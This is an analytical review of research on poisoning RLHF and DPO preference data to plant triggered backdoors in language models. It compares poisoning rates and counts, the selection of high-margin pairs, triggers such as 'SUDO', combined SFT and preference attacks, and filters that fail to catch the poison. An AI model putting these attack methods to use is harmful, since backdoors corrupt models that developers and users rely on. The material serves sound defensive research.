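A large margin means that clean training taught the policy to favour the chosen answer strongly. The attacker adds the trigger to the pairs with the largest margins and flips their labels.

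GPT-4 then rated the answers to triggered prompts from 1 (the model refuses) to 5 (it complies fully). These are the ratings for Llama-2 7B after five passes over the data.

| Poisoning rate in harmless-base | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%, and more damage than poisoning a random 5%. The drop in damage from 4% to 5% in the random column shows that the ratings are noisy, since more poison should not make the model safer.

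The 0.5% figure looks weaker on the paper's other measure. A clean reward model scored how much more harmful the answers became when the prompt contained the trigger, and Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated this for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, two other open-weight models. Again after five passes:

| Model | Random, 0.5% | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
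| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

In all three models, 0.5% selected poison had a clear effect, but a smaller one than 4% random poison. At 1%, selected poison roughly matched the random attack on Llama and Gemma and had a larger effect on Mistral. So 1% is a fairer equivalent to 4% random poison than 0.5% is, and selection cuts the poison needed to about a quarter, not a tenth. The number of passes also matters. After two passes, the GPT-4 rating for Llama-2 at 0.5% selected poison was 2.09, close to the 1.99 for random pairs.

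It is unclear why selection helps so much. DPO weights each flipped pair's effect on the policy by $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the policy's current margin on the original labels. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.95 at a margin of 3. It can't exceed 1, so a larger margin can at most double a pair's effect compared with zero margin. A more likely explanation is that the selected pairs also have the clearest contrast between a harmless answer and a harmful one. In many harmless-base pairs both answers are mild, and flipping those does little to make the policy more harmful.

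A crowdworker, who sees only their own share of the data, couldn't make this selection. The selection also depends on which model the developer will train. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama-2 shared almost none with either. Someone who publishes a preference dataset for others to download sees all of the data, but would still have to guess the model.

Under PPO, Rando and Tramèr's oracle attacker gained little from choosing which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it, since a pair that strongly affects the reward model may not strongly affect the policy. This is still a guess because nobody has searched for the most damaging pairs under PPO as Pathmanathan's team did for DPO.

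Work outside DPO also suggests that tests that poison examples at random understate the danger. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on example answers, keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed and changing only which ones were poisoned. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Choosing which examples to poison can also make an attack harder to notice. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of a reward model's labels, using the model's internal features to find safety-related pairs. This damaged the model's safety judgements but left its scores on ordinary chat mostly intact. Choosing pairs by the gap in reward damaged both.

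Choosing which pairs to flip helps the attacker less when there is no trigger. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, which is close to the toy model's one-half mark.

### Filtering out the poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried several standard filters on data with 5% poison. Two of them, which flag outliers in the model's internal representations or in the direction that examples push its weights, failed to separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. A third removes the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the assumption that poisoned labels are hard to fit. It also missed most of the poison.

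Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss worked better, catching about 60% of the selected poisoned pairs but few of the random ones. If selected pairs make up 5% of the dataset, the 40% that the filter misses still amount to 2% of the dataset, which is more than the attack needs. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a similar pattern in SFT, where poisoned examples had lower loss than clean ones after two passes. A model learns a consistent trigger easily, so a filter that removes hard examples tends to miss the poisoned ones.

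Yang and colleagues' robust DPO method calculates how far flipping each pair could shift training, then removes the $K$ pairs with the most potential influence, without trying to identify which are poisoned. $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A milder version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The method helps most against attackers who pick influential pairs, but the developer also loses some of the most informative honest data. Its guarantees cover log-linear policies, and it has had only preliminary tests on small neural networks, so it is unclear how well it would protect a full language model.

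### Learning a preference without writing the answer

In the DPO test in *BenchDoor* (October 2026), the attack was weak even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer took a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. The models had clean SFT, followed by a single pass of DPO.

| Model | Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's answer is more probable | Attack success on new prompts |
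|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, before DPO | 6.5% | 1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, after DPO | 98.7% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before DPO | 1.3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after DPO | 99.6% | 7% |

Researchers would have called both attacks almost perfect if they had measured success by the preference alone, as they do for reward models. DPO only has to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose the log-probability of the attacker's answer falls from −50 to −51 during training, while that of the other answer falls from −45 to −60. The attacker's answer is now much more probable than the other, but the policy is less likely to write it than before. SFT raises the probability of the attacker's answer directly, and the paper's SFT attacks succeeded 82–100% of the time at poisoning rates of 2–10%, though on different tasks.

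The preference column covers pairs the models had trained on, so some of the gap may be ordinary memorisation. Each result also comes from a single run. More training passes might have closed the gap, since Pathmanathan and colleagues' ratings rose so much between the second pass and the fifth.

### What theory can say about the number of pairs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematical bounds on how many poisoned preference pairs an attacker needs. Their attacker adds pairs to a clean dataset to steer training towards a target policy. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can write pairs with any features, that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, and that policies are log-linear.

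For RLHF with single-turn answers, they prove that some attack succeeds with no more than

$$\frac{1}{\xi}\Big(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\,\bar{n}\,\|\omega^\dagger\|\Big)$$

added pairs, rounded up. Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ is a set of reward weights that would produce the target policy, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. The bound grows in proportion to the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this as the amount an attacker needs to add, but it is an upper bound: that many pairs are enough, and far fewer might do. It is also very loose. Unless $\|\omega^\dagger\|$ is below about 0.14, the bound is larger than the clean dataset itself.

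For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number of pairs that no attack can do without. Ignoring rounding, it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 - \bar{n},$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the weights of the target and starting policies and $\epsilon'$ sets how close the attacker has to get. Because the formula subtracts $\bar{n}$, a large enough clean dataset pushes it below zero, and it then rules out nothing. It can't be used to check whether 0.5% or 5% of a dataset like harmless-base is too little.

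From these bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF. The results don't strictly conflict, because Nika and colleagues analyze custom-written pairs in a simplified model, while Pathmanathan and colleagues test flipped labels in real networks. In those tests, DPO was more vulnerable only when the attacker could choose which pairs to flip.

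## What changes with model size and dataset size

Most of the thresholds so far come from 7B models trained on the same 42,537 preference pairs. Commercial developers usually train bigger models on more data, so it matters whether the thresholds change with model size or dataset size.

The early comparisons provide limited evidence about how model size affects robustness. Rando and Tramèr found matching thresholds for their 7B and 13B policies and concluded that size doesn't affect robustness, but they trained both policies against a 7B reward model, and the larger policy was less than twice the size of the smaller one. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a 770-million-parameter reward model was vulnerable, as was their usual 3B one, but they used only one size of policy.

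### Twenty-two models

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was first fine-tuned on clean data (SFT), then trained with one pass of DPO on poisoned preference pairs. The trigger was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

They ran two kinds of attack, with four targets each:

- Content injection makes the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. GPT-4o-mini worked the name into the chosen answer in 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's full dataset, or about 4,800 of 160,800.
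- Alignment deterioration makes answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The attacker flipped 5% of UltraFeedback (3,098 of 61,966 pairs), a dataset that scores answers separately on those four qualities. The flipped pairs had answers of similar overall quality that differed sharply on the targeted one.

The table gives averages over the four targets for three model families. Quality is a reward model's score, and clean models score roughly 40 to 75.

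| Model | Rise in mentions (percentage points) | Loss of quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |

In content injection, larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly more vulnerable than smaller ones, while larger Llama-2 and Yi models were less vulnerable. Fu and colleagues conclude that size alone gives no protection and that its effect depends on the model family.

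Results also vary widely around the averages. The trigger made Qwen-2.5 7B mention Starbucks 78 points more often, but Tesla only 4 points and Trump 2. The choice of trigger matters just as much. Llama-3 8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often when the trigger was "What do you think?" and 96.6 points more often when it was "SUDO". For Qwen-1.5 14B, the increases were 64.8 and 99.4 points, so the large gap between the two models almost vanished with the more distinctive trigger. Any ranking of models by size could also change with the trigger.

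Alignment deterioration looks more consistent. In all six families that the study tested at more than one size, the largest model lost more quality than the smallest. But larger models also start with higher scores, so their scores can drop further. The trigger lowered the helpfulness score of Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 46.0 to 10.3 and that of the 14B model from 65.1 to 12.0, leaving them about equally unhelpful.

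### A smooth curve can look like a threshold

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% for three of the models. They describe the result as log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the effect rises in a straight line with the poisoning rate. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, their fitted equation is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2.

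| Poisoning rate in Anthropic's full dataset | Answers mentioning Tesla, from the equation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 79% |

The attack's success rate rises continuously along this curve, so the threshold depends on the definition of success. It is 3.6% if success means corrupting 10% of answers, and 4.7% if it means corrupting 50%. The jump that Rando and Tramèr saw between 4% and 5% could be the steep part of a similar curve, although they used a different attack and PPO instead of DPO.

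At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the log-linear equation from Fu and colleagues predicts that Tesla mentions rise only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This suggests that a tiny amount of poison has little effect, although Fu and colleagues take the relation to mean that it can change a model dramatically.

The exact shape of the curve is doubtful. For Llama-3 8B and Trump, the fitted equation predicts mentions in about 190% of answers at a 3% poisoning rate. For Qwen-1.5 14B and Tesla, it predicts 6%, but the main experiment measured about 65%. The paper also describes its plot as logarithmic on both axes. A straight line on such a plot would be a power law, which rises less abruptly than the fitted exponential, though neither has a sharp threshold.

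### Poisoning SFT and preference data together

Sanderson and colleagues tested Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, along with Llama-3 8B. They used the same trigger sentence to poison random refusal examples in the SFT data, random pairs in harmless-base, or both. They ran each stage for one pass, and checked whether the final model complied with 250 held-out harmful requests.

These are their DPO results for Qwen3 1.7B, with approximate counts of poisoned examples worked out from the rates:

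| SFT refusals poisoned | Harmless-base pairs poisoned | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |

The last two rows used clean SFT data, so random flips at a 2% rate were enough on their own. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4–5% for random pairs under DPO. Sanderson and colleagues' more lenient test may explain some of the difference, since it counted any reply that agreed to help, even if the reply then gave no information. Pathmanathan's team used graded ratings, in which such a reply would probably score lower.

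Sanderson and colleagues add the two poisoning rates together to get a total budget, although the rates apply to datasets of very different sizes. By their measure, poisoning 0.5% of refusals and 1% of pairs takes the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of pairs, and poisoning 2% of refusals and 0.5% of pairs takes a larger one. Counted in examples, the first combination, which reached 100%, used about 30% fewer than poisoning 1.5% of the pairs. The second, which reached only 60.8%, used fewer still, so its weaker result isn't surprising.

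PPO was much harder to poison. With clean SFT data, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs left attack success near zero. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals as well made the attack work in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning even 0.5% of the refusals made triggered answers clearly more harmful. The combined attack did not work on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced one of these results. Its chart of PPO attack success covers every combination of SFT and preference poisoning, and shows an effect only when both stages are poisoned. The caption names Qwen3 1.7B, but according to the text and two other charts, the attack never worked on that model. The chart probably shows a larger model, perhaps Llama-3 8B, since the paper's reward scores for that model follow the same pattern.

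Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the combined attack works under PPO only if the model has enough capacity. Qwen3 1.7B can learn the trigger, since DPO taught it to comply every time. The attack may have failed under PPO because the model sampled too few harmful answers for PPO to reward, or because its reward model was less thoroughly corrupted. Only one model failed, so this is weak evidence for a minimum size, and it gives no reason to expect models much larger than 8B to be easier to poison.

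The combined attack also depends on using the same trigger in the SFT and preference data. When the team gave Llama-3 8B one trigger in 1% of the SFT refusals and a different one in 3% of the preference pairs, neither had much effect after PPO. A round of clean DPO between SFT and PPO also largely removed the SFT backdoor, and poisoning 5% of the preference pairs for PPO didn't restore it.

### What this means for the 5% figure

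Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the SFT data in their main experiments, so their 5% threshold is best compared with the combined attacks that Sanderson and colleagues ran. An attacker who can reach only the preference data may need to poison more than 5% of it to corrupt a model trained with PPO.

But the two experiments also differ in their SFT data. Rando and Tramèr's contained about 2,100 poisoned examples at the 5% rate, many only mildly harmful, whereas Sanderson's team used at most a few hundred fully compliant ones. Sanderson's SFT data also included thousands of explicit refusals, which probably made the policy less likely to produce harmful answers that PPO could reinforce.

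The strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which Sanderson's team set at $\beta = 0.3$, may also matter. In the two-answer calculation used earlier for PPO, a reward gap of 0.5 could raise a 1% chance of compliance to 60% when $\beta$ was 0.1, but only to about 5% when $\beta$ is 0.3. If poisoned SFT data had first lifted the chance to 20%, the same gap would raise it to 57%. This could explain why the attack needed both stages, although real reward gaps may be much larger or smaller than 0.5.

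### Fraction or count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. A percentage threshold would imply that the number rises with the dataset. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

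About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Model size and dataset size grew together, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the extra clean text. But the team also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most.

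Their fine-tuning tests are closer to RLHF. They used example answers to train Llama-3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset. According to the curve they fitted, 80% attack success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that other curves would fit the results too.

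In another test, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. At all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 total examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

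*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar constant for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. About 200 poisoned prompts were enough in datasets of 8,000 to 13,000.

These counts don't carry over directly to preference data. Each poisoned pretraining document contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish, and the model learned from every token, whereas a flipped preference pair gives a reward model only one comparison to learn from.

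The clean data also differs between the Llama test and harmless-base. For every poisoned example in the Llama test, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request with a refusal, and the rest of the data was harmless instructions. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore added almost nothing that taught the model to refuse. In harmless-base, a large share of the clean pairs teach refusal, so adding more of them strengthens the behaviour that the trigger has to overcome. The Llama test shows that unrelated data dilutes poison very little, but it doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for every kind of data.

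Later training can also undo a backdoor planted with a small number of poisoned examples. When Souly's team put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues saw the same when they followed poisoned SFT with clean DPO or PPO.

Rando and Tramèr believe the rate matters more under PPO, but their evidence is their two-pass run, which can't settle the question. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would put the same 2,000 flipped pairs into preference datasets of 40,000, 80,000 and 160,000 pairs and run all of RLHF on each.

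### When the public supplies the feedback

The closest thing to such a test uses votes instead of pairs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can ask it to flip a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, then upvote the false one whenever it comes up. The developer then trains on all the votes with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a method similar to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

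In one experiment, researchers planted fake financial news, such as a one-day 9% fall in the US stock market. They varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary votes separately and trained the model 240 times for each combination. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false statement than to a true one.

| Ordinary votes | False statement preferred, no poisoned votes | False statement preferred, 1,000 poisoned votes | Poisoning rate with 1,000 |
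|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

With five times as many ordinary votes, the poisoning rate fell by almost three quarters, but the attack's effect fell by only about 30%, from 58 points to 41. The number of poisoned votes therefore mattered more here than their share of the data.

The ordinary votes might have helped more in a real product. They came from UltraFeedback, which the model, Zephyr 7B, had already trained on, so Hilel and colleagues expected them to change little. The test is also lenient, since a model can rank a false sentence above a true one without ever writing it. Some goals also took far more poisoned votes. Making the model prefer insecure code 53% of the time took 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000.

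Who could carry out an attack depends largely on whether the fraction or the number of poisoned votes matters. A contractor can poison only the share of the work they are given, which might be several per cent in a small team. A member of the public can cast many votes on a popular product, but these will be a tiny share of the total. If a service trains on a million votes, poisoning 5% would take 50,000 votes, which would require an organised campaign or a network of fake accounts. One patient person could cast a thousand, unless the developer limits votes per user or filters out suspicious ones. But a thousand votes would be only 0.1% of the data, and Hilel's team never mixed that many poisoned votes with more than 10,000 ordinary ones.
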